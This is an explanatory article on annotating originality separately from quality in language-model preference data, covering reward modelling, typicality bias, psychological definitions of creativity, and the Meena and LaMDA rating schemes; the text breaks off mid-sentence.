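# Rating originality separately from quality in preference data for language models

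## Why originality is rated apart from quality

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that simply continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this second stage relies on people, or other language models, comparing answers and recording which are better. They usually record a single verdict for each pair, but in some annotation schemes raters also score how original, interesting or creative an answer is, separately from whether it is correct or helpful. The case for this extra score depends on how the verdicts are used afterwards.

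### From a pair of answers to a trained model

The basic unit of data is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes three steps for producing such data. A model writes candidate answers to a prompt, an evaluator judges them, and the developer converts the judgements into a form that a training algorithm can use, such as scores, pairs or rankings. The evaluator was originally a person, but developers now often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to score answers, because it is cheaper and its verdicts are easier to reproduce.

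In the classic procedure the pairs train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements by giving each answer a score, r. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Diverging Preferences*, a widely used way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the gap between the scores affects the probability. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each answer has just one score, so that number has to combine everything a rater liked or disliked about it.

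The reward model's scores then train the policy, the language model that the developer wants to improve. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible on average, where old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities of an answer y before and after training:

reward(y) − β × log(new(y) / old(y))

The second term penalises drift from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the policy can end up producing odd text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Song describes three common algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the two stages above. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. None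 of these algorithms can recover why an answer was preferred if the labels don't record the reason.

### What a single verdict leaves out

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sea salty?" The first answer explains that rivers dissolve minerals from rock and carry them to the sea, where water evaporates and the salt stays behind. This explanation is correct and could be found in nearly any textbook. The second answer compares the sea to a bank account in which rivers have deposited salt for billions of years, while the sun withdraws only fresh water. Few readers will have seen this comparison before, but the answer also falsely claims that the sea grows noticeably saltier every century.

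One rater chooses the stock answer because the other answer contains an error. A second rater chooses the other answer because its bank account comparison makes the process easy to picture and the error seems minor. A reward model trained on only these two votes would do best to give both answers the same score, as it would if nobody could tell them apart. If four out of five raters chose the stock answer, the policy would learn to avoid the other answer as a whole, including the bank account comparison as well as the false sentence.

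If both raters score the answers from 0 to 4 on correctness and originality, they might agree completely, giving the stock answer 4 for correctness and 1 for originality, and the bank account answer 2 and 4. They would still choose differently, because one of them cares more about accuracy. They disagree only about how to weight the two properties, and a developer can set those weights deliberately, with different weights for medical questions and for fiction. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *HELPSTEER* that creativity and humour can improve a story, add nothing to text classification, and may harm formal business writing.

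Originality, or novelty, is how new or uncommon a response is compared with what one would expect for the prompt. Quality is how well a response does its task, regardless of its originality. Different studies measure quality as correctness, helpfulness or an overall score. Creativity requires both originality and usefulness. An attribute rating scores one named property of a response, such as correctness or originality.

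Real raters do disagree in the way the example supposes, although originality accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes in two preference datasets and found that raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these disputes and noted the causes, often several for one pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. "Aesthetic taste", which mostly concerned creative writing, played a part in 14% and 22%, and outright errors in 14% and 24%. Taste covers more than originality, so we can't tell from these figures how often originality itself divides raters, but they do show that a dissenting vote is often a considered preference, though standard methods treat it as noise.

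Reward models tend to obscure disagreement between raters. One model, trained on pooled HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5, scored two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on which was better. The gap was still 1.34 points when raters had strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every rater's vote instead of the pooled label did not fix this. More votes of the same kind show that raters disagree, but not what they disagree about.

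### Three ways of asking

An annotation scheme can put the question to raters in three main formats. For the two answers about the sea, the first rater would leave these records:

| Format | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| One overall choice | The stock answer is better |
| Scores per attribute | Stock answer: correctness 4, originality 1. Bank account: correctness 2, originality 4 |
| A choice per attribute | More correct: the stock answer. More original: the bank account |

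Choosing the better answer overall is the simplest task for raters, and their choices can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula. But a reward model has to infer the reasons for those choices, and may infer the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues warn that when longer answers tend to win, a model can learn to associate length with helpfulness and then favour long answers that are unhelpful.

For the HelpSteer dataset, raters saw each response alone and scored it from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not originality. The work of scoring grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the work of comparing every pair grows much faster. Ten answers to a prompt need ten sets of scores but 45 comparisons. However, scoring requires raters to use the scale in the same way. One person's 2 for originality may be another's 3, and a rater who sees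 answers one at a time has to imagine what a usual answer would look like.

Asking annotators to choose between two answers on each attribute avoids part of that difficulty, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which answer is more original. MultiPref uses this format. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it holds 10,461 pairs, each with separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness alongside an overall preference. It too has no question about originality. A choice also doesn't show how original an answer is, since the more original of two answers may be quite ordinary if the other is a cliché. A developer can get a choice by subtracting one score from the other, but cannot recover the scores from the choice.

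A dataset can score originality separately and still lose the distinction when it combines the scores into one preference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes how professional evaluators built WritingPreferenceBench, a test of preferences in creative writing. They scored each text from 0 to 3 on creativity (which covered originality and imagination), style and emotional resonance, and these scores determined the preferred text in each pair. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, instructs language models acting as judges to make a single pick based on all three properties. A correct pick therefore doesn't show whether the judge noticed originality or only good style.

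### Evidence that raters mark down unusual text

If overall verdicts were neutral about originality, leaving it out would cost little. There is some evidence that they lean against unusual text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the lean typicality bias: raters prefer familiar, predictable text when its other merits are equal. Their argument starts from psychology. People tend to like what they have met before, and they take text that is easy to process to be truer and better. The paper turns this into an equation for the reward that raters' judgements imply:

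reward = true usefulness + α × log-probability under a base model + noise

Log-probability under a base model is a proxy for typicality, because the model has learned which text is common. If α is above zero, raters score text higher simply because its wording is predictable.

To estimate α while holding usefulness constant, the team formed 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score. They computed each response's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, as a measure of how typical it was. A Bradley-Terry regression showed that the more typical response in a pair had the higher helpfulness score more often than chance would predict. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the first model and 0.65 with the second, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation less typical than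 its rival to one standard deviation more typical raised a response's chance of the higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points, from roughly 41% to roughly 59%. On all 28,283 pairs, controlling for the difference in correctness, α was 0.46 and 0.49.

This analysis was possible only because HelpSteer's raters scored correctness separately from helpfulness. With a single overall label, nobody could tell whether raters preferred the predictable answer because it was predictable or because it was right. The same paper also covers four other preference datasets, most of which lack separate scores. For these, the team could only count how often the preferred response was also the more probable one. The rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. Typicality bias could explain this, but so could raters rightly preferring accurate answers that happen to read conventionally.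 One of the four, UltraFeedback, takes its labels from GPT-4, so it is not evidence about human taste.

The matched estimate also has weaknesses. HelpSteer's raters scored responses one at a time, so the outcome is a difference between two helpfulness scores, not a direct choice. A more serious problem is that the pairs are matched only on correctness. Muddled prose is also improbable, and Wang and colleagues themselves use a base model's perplexity, which is calculated from the same per-token probabilities, as their automatic measure of coherence. Some of the apparent dislike of unusual text may therefore be a reasonable dislike of unclear text. Matching pairs on HelpSteer's coherence scores as well would reduce this doubt. Improbable text is also not the same as original text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier findings that sampling less probable words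 has a stronger effect on incoherence than on how novel readers find the text. The estimate is decent evidence that raters reward predictable wording, but only indirect evidence that they penalise originality.

Even a modest lean can grow in training. If the equation for the reward holds and the base model is the starting point, the best policy under the drift penalty satisfies

new(y) ∝ old(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness(y) / β)

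Suppose the starting model would tell two jokes 60% and 40% of the time. If the jokes are equally good, their usefulness terms cancel, and with α/β at 4 the trained model tells the first joke 88% of the time. (The 0.57 estimate cannot go directly into this formula because it concerns the average per token, while the formula concerns the whole response.) The shift from 60% to 88% is a mild case of mode collapse, in which a model repeats a few stock outputs although many others would also work. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, and that larger preference datasets do not remove it.

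How much of the sameness in model writing comes from preference labels is disputed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traces the loss of variety to preference training, after which 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, drew answers that all meant the same thing. On factual questions, that may not be a loss. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two small open model families through training and measured how surprising each family's short stories were to a base model from the other family. Nearly all of the drop in surprise came at supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers and no preference label is involved. The stories became 9% less surprising per token in one family and 25% in the other, and the preference training that followed, DPO, added nothing further on this measure. On a second measure, how familiar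 the stories were to each family's own trained model, the narrowing continued through DPO. The study is small, with ten prompts and models of 7 billion parameters, but it suggests that raters are not responsible for all of the sameness.

### What a separate rating has to achieve

A separate originality score is worth collecting only if the distinction between originality and quality lasts from the raters' judgments through to the trained policy. Raters must first be able to tell the two criteria apart. If a rater marks the bank-account image down as unoriginal because the sentence about the sea is false (a halo effect), the originality score mostly repeats the quality score.

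The reward then has to keep the criteria separate. With equal weights, the stock answer totals 5 and the bank account 6, but the stock answer wins by 9 to 8 if correctness counts twice. The developer has to choose these weights knowingly, and they matter little if nearly every answer receives the same originality score, because that score then adds about the same amount to every total.

Finally, training has to respond to the difference, which it can do only through the answers the model produces. If every answer that GRPO samples for a prompt is the textbook one, they all get the same originality score. Subtracting the group's average then leaves zero, so the policy learns nothing about originality from that prompt.

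## Novelty and usefulness as the two criteria of creativity

Psychologists had people rate originality separately from other merits decades before anyone trained a language model on preferences. Their experiments are directly relevant to whether raters can tell originality from quality, and how much each counts in people's overall judgment of an idea.

### The standard definition and a possible third criterion

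Psychology's standard definition of creativity has two criteria, novelty and usefulness. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger trace it to the 1950s in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012). They call the second criterion effectiveness, and other psychologists call it appropriateness or value. In 1953 Morris Stein described creative work as novel work that some group accepts as useful or satisfying, and in 1955 Frank Barron required a response to be both uncommon and adapted to reality. Barron called responses that met both conditions "original", so an older study of "originality" may concern creativity in this two-part sense.

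Neither novelty nor usefulness alone makes an answer creative. If someone asks why the sea is salty, a string of random letters is almost certainly an answer nobody has given before, but it explains nothing. A sentence copied from a school textbook answers the question correctly, but the reader may have seen it a dozen times. A rater who scored only novelty would rank the random letters first, while one who scored only usefulness would give the copied sentence the same score as an equally good explanation that nobody had thought of.

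The philosopher Margaret Boden adds a third criterion, surprise, and Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, defends it by analogy with patents. The US Patent Office requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Tomorrow's weather forecast is new and useful, but a trained forecaster reaches it by routine steps, so it would fail the test of not being obvious.

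Simonton's example comes from physics. The Michelson-Morley experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. Two explanations of this failure lead to the same equations. The Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction kept the ether and modified the existing theory, while Einstein's special relativity dropped some of that theory's central assumptions. Simonton argues that the two explanations are equally novel and useful, and that only surprise makes Einstein's more creative. One could answer that Einstein's explanation was more novel because it changed more of the theory.

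Experiments often don't separate novelty from surprise. Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, asked people to rate novelty by considering how "novel, unusual, or unexpected" each idea was, so the resulting scores also include surprise.

### Adding, multiplying or setting a minimum

The definition requires both criteria but does not specify how to combine their scores. The table compares three rules for combining them, using answers about the sea's saltiness scored from 0 to 1. The scores for the stock answer and the bank account comparison are their earlier originality and correctness scores divided by four. Under the threshold rule, an answer's score is its novelty if its usefulness is at least 0.5.

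| Answer | Novelty | Usefulness | Sum | Product | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Excluded |
| Copied textbook sentence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock answer | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bank account comparison | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding the scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a zero on the other, so random letters do nearly as well as the stock answer. Simonton makes the same objection with two examples, a wheel reinvented in the 21st century and an aeroplane built entirely of cinder blocks. Addition would rate both as highly creative. He therefore multiplies novelty, usefulness and surprise, so that a zero on any of them makes the product zero.

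Multiplying novelty by usefulness gives a useless answer a score of zero only if the scale has a true zero, as Simonton acknowledges. On the many rating forms that run from 1 to 10, random letters would get 10 for novelty and 1 for usefulness, and their product of 10 would beat the 9 of an answer that scored 3 on both. Subtracting one point from every rating before multiplying fixes this case, since the random letters then score 0 and the other answer scores 4, but it assumes that raters who tick the lowest box mean "none at all".

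A threshold is the easiest rule to explain to raters, but the result can depend heavily on where it is set. If the minimum for usefulness were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the bank account comparison would be excluded instead of ranked first. A threshold also gives no credit for usefulness above the minimum.

Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean, which keeps the zero of the product but lets the importance of each criterion vary with the context. With weights that add up to 1, the formula is

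creativity = novelty^w × usefulness^(1 − w)

When the weight w is 0.5, the bank account comparison scores 0.71 and the stock answer 0.50. When w is 0.2, the stock answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.57. The ranking reverses at a weight of one third.

### How people weigh the two criteria

Researchers can also study which rule people seem to follow when they aren't given one. In *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?*, Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues (2015) asked 1,500 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects and to complete unfinished drawings. Eighteen judges then rated the roughly 5,000 ideas for novelty, usefulness or creativity.

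The creativity ratings followed novelty much more closely than usefulness. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues report standardised coefficients of 0.75 to 0.81 for novelty and 0.26 to 0.32 for usefulness. When novelty rose by one standard deviation and usefulness stayed the same, the creativity rating rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation or slightly more.

More novel ideas also tended to be less useful, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.48 in the two tasks, and this can hide how usefulness contributes to creativity. In a regression on just these two ratings, the plain correlation between usefulness and creativity equals the usefulness coefficient plus the novelty coefficient times the correlation between novelty and usefulness. With middling values from the study, that is 0.29 + 0.78 × (−0.5), or about −0.1. Without a separate novelty rating, a researcher might conclude that usefulness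 doesn't matter, even though it does among ideas of equal novelty.

Diedrich and colleagues also found that usefulness predicted creativity only among highly novel ideas. They therefore call novelty the first-order criterion and usefulness the second-order one. This interaction fits multiplying novelty by usefulness better than adding them, because usefulness has no effect on the product when novelty is zero. It also resembles the threshold rule with the criteria swapped, since an idea seems to need some novelty before judges give it credit for being useful.

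This order of priority may come from the tasks. Nobody who suggests an unusual use for a brick expects anyone to carry it out. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues therefore compared 48 suggested uses for a table or a shoe with ten real proposals for reviving declining cities. They recruited 121 people, most of whom rated every idea from 1 to 7, first for novelty and usefulness in separate blocks and finally for creativity, which the instructions left undefined. The researchers then ran a regression for each person and averaged the coefficients:

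| Ideas | Novelty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a table or shoe | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| City proposals | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Usefulness counted for about three times as much when the ideas were real proposals. In a second analysis, which modelled all the raters together, usefulness had a coefficient of 0.22 for the city proposals and −0.11 for the object uses. There was also an interaction for the object uses, but it differed in shape from the one in the earlier study. Usefulness lowered the creativity ratings of common ideas and made no difference to those of novel ideas. The city proposals showed no clear interaction.

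The comparison is limited because there were only ten city proposals, and each was two paragraphs long, so they differed from the object uses in more than realism. The same people also gave all three ratings, so liking an idea could have raised all of its scores. The coefficients varied widely between people, with standard deviations between 0.33 and 0.39, about as large as most of the averages. Still, a creativity rating is a risky substitute for an originality rating, because it measured little besides novelty for uses of a table or a shoe but mixed novelty and usefulness for the city proposals.

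### Separating creativity from technical skill

Another approach is to leave the criteria to the judges. Teresa Amabile began to develop the consensual assessment technique in the late 1970s. Its operational definition is that a product is creative to the extent that people familiar with its field independently agree that it is. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, describe this as theoretically neutral in the dispute over what the criteria should be.

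In the procedure that Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) describe in *Consensual Assessment*, participants make something open-ended, such as a collage, a poem or a story. The judges rate these products without discussing them, and receive no training or definition of creativity from the researchers. Each judge sees the products in a different random order. Judges compare the products with one another rather than with the greatest works in the field, because nearly everything would score close to the bottom by that standard.

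When researchers use the technique on a new kind of task, they also ask for ratings of technical quality and, where relevant, aesthetic appeal. Many earlier procedures had not distinguished these properties from creativity. One exception came in 1976, when Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi asked expert and non-expert judges to score drawings separately on originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value. The judges used their own idea of each quality.

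The researchers first check how well the judges agree on each rating. They then run a factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together. If creativity and technical quality fall in the same group, the judges may have made one general judgement and recorded it twice. In Amabile's early studies of paper collages, creativity and technical quality formed largely separate factors. Creativity ratings were grouped with ratings of novelty, and technical quality ratings with those of neatness and organisation.

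That is encouraging for separate labels, but the evidence comes from collages, and judges of poems might find skill and creativity harder to separate. This is why Hennessey and colleagues recommend the extra ratings for every new task. The technique also separates technical quality from creativity, not from originality. Since judges decide for themselves what creativity means, some may already count how well a piece works. Defining originality for raters gives up this neutrality but makes it clearer what the score is supposed to measure.

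### Research ideas before and after anyone tries them

Research proposals are a useful test of separate ratings because a proposal can look new and promising and still fail when carried out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each. A system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. To hide authorship, the team used a language model to put all the proposals into one style and checked that the human ideas kept their content. In 298 reviews, 79 researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and the idea overall.

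The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, and slightly higher overall, 4.85 against 4.68, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the reviewers had given only an overall score, their ratings would not have shown the clearest difference between the two groups, which was in novelty.

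The correlations between the criteria show which ones the reviewers kept apart:

| Criterion | Correlation with novelty | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Expected effectiveness | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Feasibility | −0.07 | 0.10 |

Novelty and feasibility scores were almost unrelated, so the reviewers did not assume that novel ideas were impractical. They also tended to expect more novel ideas to be more effective. The strong trade-off that Diedrich and colleagues found did not appear here, perhaps because "usefulness" covers both whether an idea can be carried out and whether it would help. Novelty and excitement scores were close enough that scoring excitement separately adds much less information. Feasibility had so little to do with the overall score that anyone who wants workable ideas would have to ask about it separately.

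These ratings are noisy. When the team split the reviewers in half, the two halves' agreement on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters was 56%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Reviewers also had to judge effectiveness without any results. The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas, since on average they placed the submitted idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

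In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from the first study. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects. The averages below cover 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas.

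| Criterion | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

In the follow-up, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four criteria. The AI ideas also ended with lower averages, but none of the final differences was significant when each idea was counted once. The follow-up therefore supports the claim that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it does not establish that the human ideas were better.

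The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, because the second group of reviewers saw actual results, while the first had only a forecast. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since an idea does not become less new when it fails. A full paper may have made it easier to recognise a known method behind an unfamiliar description. Disappointing results may also have lowered the novelty scores through a halo effect. The study can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a proposal's novelty score may not hold for the finished work.

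A high novelty score for one idea is also weak evidence that the whole set is varied. The AI system in the first study generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. Each reviewer saw only a handful of proposals, so they could not have noticed this repetition. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the distribution of model-generated ideas with that of ideas in published papers, instead of rating ideas one by one.

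### Novelty and enjoyment in AI stories

No experiment can show whether an idea in fiction works, so researchers need another measure of quality. Sathya, Huang and Cheng chose enjoyment in *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, a paper for a March 2026 Japanese conference without peer review. They used the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro to write 12 stories of 350 to 450 words, on three topics in four tones (surreal, melancholic, witty and clinical). They then recruited 115 English speakers from North America and the UK online. Each person read one story and rated its creativity and their enjoyment of it. Participants next scored 11 narrower properties, which the researchers grouped into novelty, emotional resonance, value (engagement, style and coherence) and adherence to the requested topic and tone, and then rated creativity again.

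Creativity and enjoyment ratings were strongly correlated, at 0.76 for the first creativity rating. When the researchers divided the second creativity ratings and the enjoyment ratings into high and low, 16 people had rated their story high on creativity but low on enjoyment, and only four did the reverse. The 41 people who raised their creativity rating the second time had enjoyed their story less on average (3.25) than those who left it unchanged (4.74).

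The paper's main claim is that novelty drives creativity while resonance and value drive enjoyment, but its own figures support only part of this. The regression in its appendix gives these weights:

| Rating to predict | Novelty | Resonance | Value | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| Enjoyment | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Novelty helps predict creativity ratings but adds almost nothing to predictions of enjoyment. Yet resonance has the largest weight for both, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two ratings depend on largely different features. The appendix and the main text also give conflicting weights for narrower properties. For example, the weight of fresh vocabulary for creativity is 0.44 in one and 0.18 in the other.

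The correlations are also hard to interpret because each person rated only one story. If some readers rate generously and others strictly, their creativity and enjoyment ratings could correlate even if the stories did not differ. The data suggest that readers can find a story novel without enjoying it, but they cannot show that making a story more novel would make it less enjoyable.

### What usefulness means for a poem or a joke

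The turn to enjoyment relates to an old objection to the standard definition, which is that a poem or a joke isn't useful in any ordinary sense. The objection is strongest against narrow definitions that would exclude even a good sonnet, such as "functional creativity", which Deckert (2016) discusses in *Tensions in Creative Products*. The term covers novel products that serve a useful social purpose, typically engineered or manufactured goods.

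Most psychologists say the usefulness criterion has always been broad. Amabile's definition accepts a response that is "appropriate, useful, correct, or valuable", and Lubart and Thornhill-Miller, in *Creativity*, require only value in a social context. A joke has that value if it makes people laugh. Simonton describes usefulness "in a broad aesthetic sense" and suggests that a Song dynasty landscape painting probably has more of it than a Jackson Pollock canvas, because its appeal is likely to be more universal and lasting.

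This reply preserves the definition but makes the criterion vaguer. Simonton's example ties value to breadth of appeal, which would count against a difficult poem that matters deeply to a few readers. A rater scoring a poem for "usefulness" must choose between the two views without guidance. Under Lloyd-Cox and colleagues' instructions to consider how "useful, effective, or practical" an idea was, most poems would score near the bottom of the scale.

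Novelty and usefulness are hard to rate separately in some kinds of writing, because novelty is part of what makes a response good. A joke usually depends on surprise, and someone who knows the punchline will often find it less funny. A score for funniness therefore already reflects some of the joke's novelty, and adding a separate novelty score counts that part twice. The two properties can still differ, since an old joke can amuse someone who hasn't heard it and a joke with a new premise can fail to be funny. Raters could record both cases if the form asked whether the joke was funny, rather than useful, and asked separately how much it resembled other jokes on the same subject.

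## Sensibleness, specificity and interestingness ratings in dialogue training

Chatbots tended to give bland replies, because a bot can avoid nearly every mistake by saying almost nothing. To address this, Google's dialogue researchers asked raters in 2020 whether a reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. By 2022 they were also asking whether it was interesting. Interestingness isn't originality, since a familiar fact can still arouse curiosity. But Google trained a large model on these ratings, and the way it collected them matters for anyone who wants a separate originality score.

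### Meena and the bot of stock replies

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. To compare it with other chatbots, they asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. In their example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would suit dozens of other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer would be specific, since it only suits a conversation about tennis.

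The team built a trivial program called GenericBot to show why rating sensibleness alone was not enough. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot that is clearly more humanlike. But they judged 0% of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39% for DialoGPT. The team's main measure, the average of the two percentages, was 35% for GenericBot and 51% for DialoGPT.

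Averaging the sensibleness and specificity scores can hide the difference that the specificity question was meant to reveal. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, had the same average, but Mitsuku's replies were more often sensible and Cleverbot's were more often specific. On a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations, crowdworkers judged 94% of human replies sensible but only 69% specific.

Five raters judged each reply, and they agreed less on specificity than on sensibleness, averaging 66% agreement against 76%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 for specificity and 0.42 for sensibleness. Adiwardana and colleagues had tried additional questions in pilot studies but dropped them because the questions added no information and raters agreed less on more subjective ones.

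Meena was trained only to predict the next token, not on any of these ratings. The versions that predicted best also scored highest on sensibleness and specificity. However, the team found that the most probable reply to a prompt is often dull. When they asked "Why do you like the ocean?" and searched for the ten most likely replies, seven were versions of "I don't like the ocean. I love it." and the other three were "Why don't you like the ocean?" Random sampling produced replies about snorkelling, marine biology and growing up in the desert. Meena therefore drew 20 random samples and used the most probable one.

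### Why LaMDA's raters also judged interestingness

Several of the same researchers later built LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explain in *LaMDA* that as models improved, sensibleness and specificity no longer separated good replies from adequate ones. In their example, a user asks "How do I throw a ball?" A reply that says to pick the ball up and then throw it is sensible and specific, but a more satisfying one describes holding the ball in both hands, swinging the arm down and up, extending the elbow and letting go.

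They called the missing property interestingness. Raters were instructed to choose "interesting" if a reply would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was "insightful, unexpected, or witty". They were to choose "not interesting" if the reply was monotonous and predictable, or if they were unsure.

Only part of this wording concerns originality. An unexpected reply qualifies, but so does an insightful reply that an expert has heard many times. The better ball-throwing answer is more detailed, but it isn't unexpected or witty, and a rater who followed the instructions closely could call it predictable. A "yes" therefore doesn't show whether the rater noticed novelty, humour or useful detail.

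To collect the training data, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on any topic, each 14 to 30 turns long. Other crowdworkers then rated the replies. The paper's main text gives the dataset's size as 121,000 turns, while its summary table lists 61,000 without explanation. The smaller figure may count only LaMDA's turns, because a total of 61,000 would average fewer than ten per conversation, below the stated minimum of 14.

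### How the gated labels work

Interestingness in LaMDA's data is a gated label, a rating that exists only if the reply has passed an earlier criterion. Each of five raters follows the same steps:

1. The rater decides whether the reply makes sense. Unless the answer is "yes", the questions stop, and specificity and interestingness both count as "no".
2. If the reply makes sense, the rater decides whether it is specific. Unless the answer is "yes", interestingness counts as "no".
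3. Only if the reply has passed both questions does the rater decide whether it is interesting.

A reply receives each label if at least three of the five raters said "yes" to it. Suppose they rate the earlier answer that compares the sea to a bank account, and one of them notices its false claim. The votes might look like this:

| Rater | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
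| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Not asked, counts as no |
| 5 | No | Not asked, counts as no | Not asked, counts as no |
| "Yes" votes | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The answer is labeled sensible and specific but not interesting, although two of the three people who judged whether it was interesting said "yes". If rater 5 liked the comparison and objected only to the false claim, asking rater 5 directly whether the answer was interesting would have produced a third "yes" and changed the label.

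The result is worse if more raters notice the error. LaMDA's instructions list "factually wrong" as a reason to mark a reply as not making sense. If three raters follow that instruction, the bank account answer gets 0 on all three labels, the same as a string of random letters. No reply in the dataset is marked as interesting but not sensible, so researchers and models cannot learn from it which flawed replies contained a good idea.

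The gate also makes the labels correlate, whatever raters think. Every interesting reply is also sensible by definition. If p is the share of replies labelled interesting and q is the share labelled sensible, the correlation between the two labels has to be

correlation = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

Before the largest LaMDA model was fine-tuned, raters judged 80.2% of its replies sensible, 49.8% specific and 15.8% interesting. If they rated specificity only for sensible replies and interestingness only for specific ones, interestingness must have a correlation of 0.22 with sensibleness and 0.43 with specificity. Raters who picked the interesting replies at random from the specific ones would produce the same figures, so these correlations don't show whether people can tell the criteria apart.

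The gate saves raters' time, and without it they might reward nonsense for being unexpected. Thoppilan and colleagues also wanted only specific replies to count as interesting. But a developer who asks every rater all three questions can still apply this rule afterwards, whereas nobody can recover the answers missing from gated data.

### From ratings to the chosen reply

LaMDA learned to predict the ratings as text. Each training example contained the conversation, a marker, the reply, the name of a criterion and a rating of 1 or 0. Training penalised only errors in predicting the rating. For the reply "not much" to "What's up?", for example, the correct rating was 1 for sensible and 0 for interesting.

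The same model could therefore write replies and score them. After writing a reply, it had to process only the criterion's name and the rating to estimate the probability of a 1, so scoring took little compute. The scores affected LaMDA's replies in two ways, neither of which involved PPO or a similar algorithm.

One was the choice between candidate replies. Before fine-tuning, the system sampled 16 candidates and picked one by its log-probability and length. The fine-tuned system removed candidates whose predicted safety was too low and ranked the rest by

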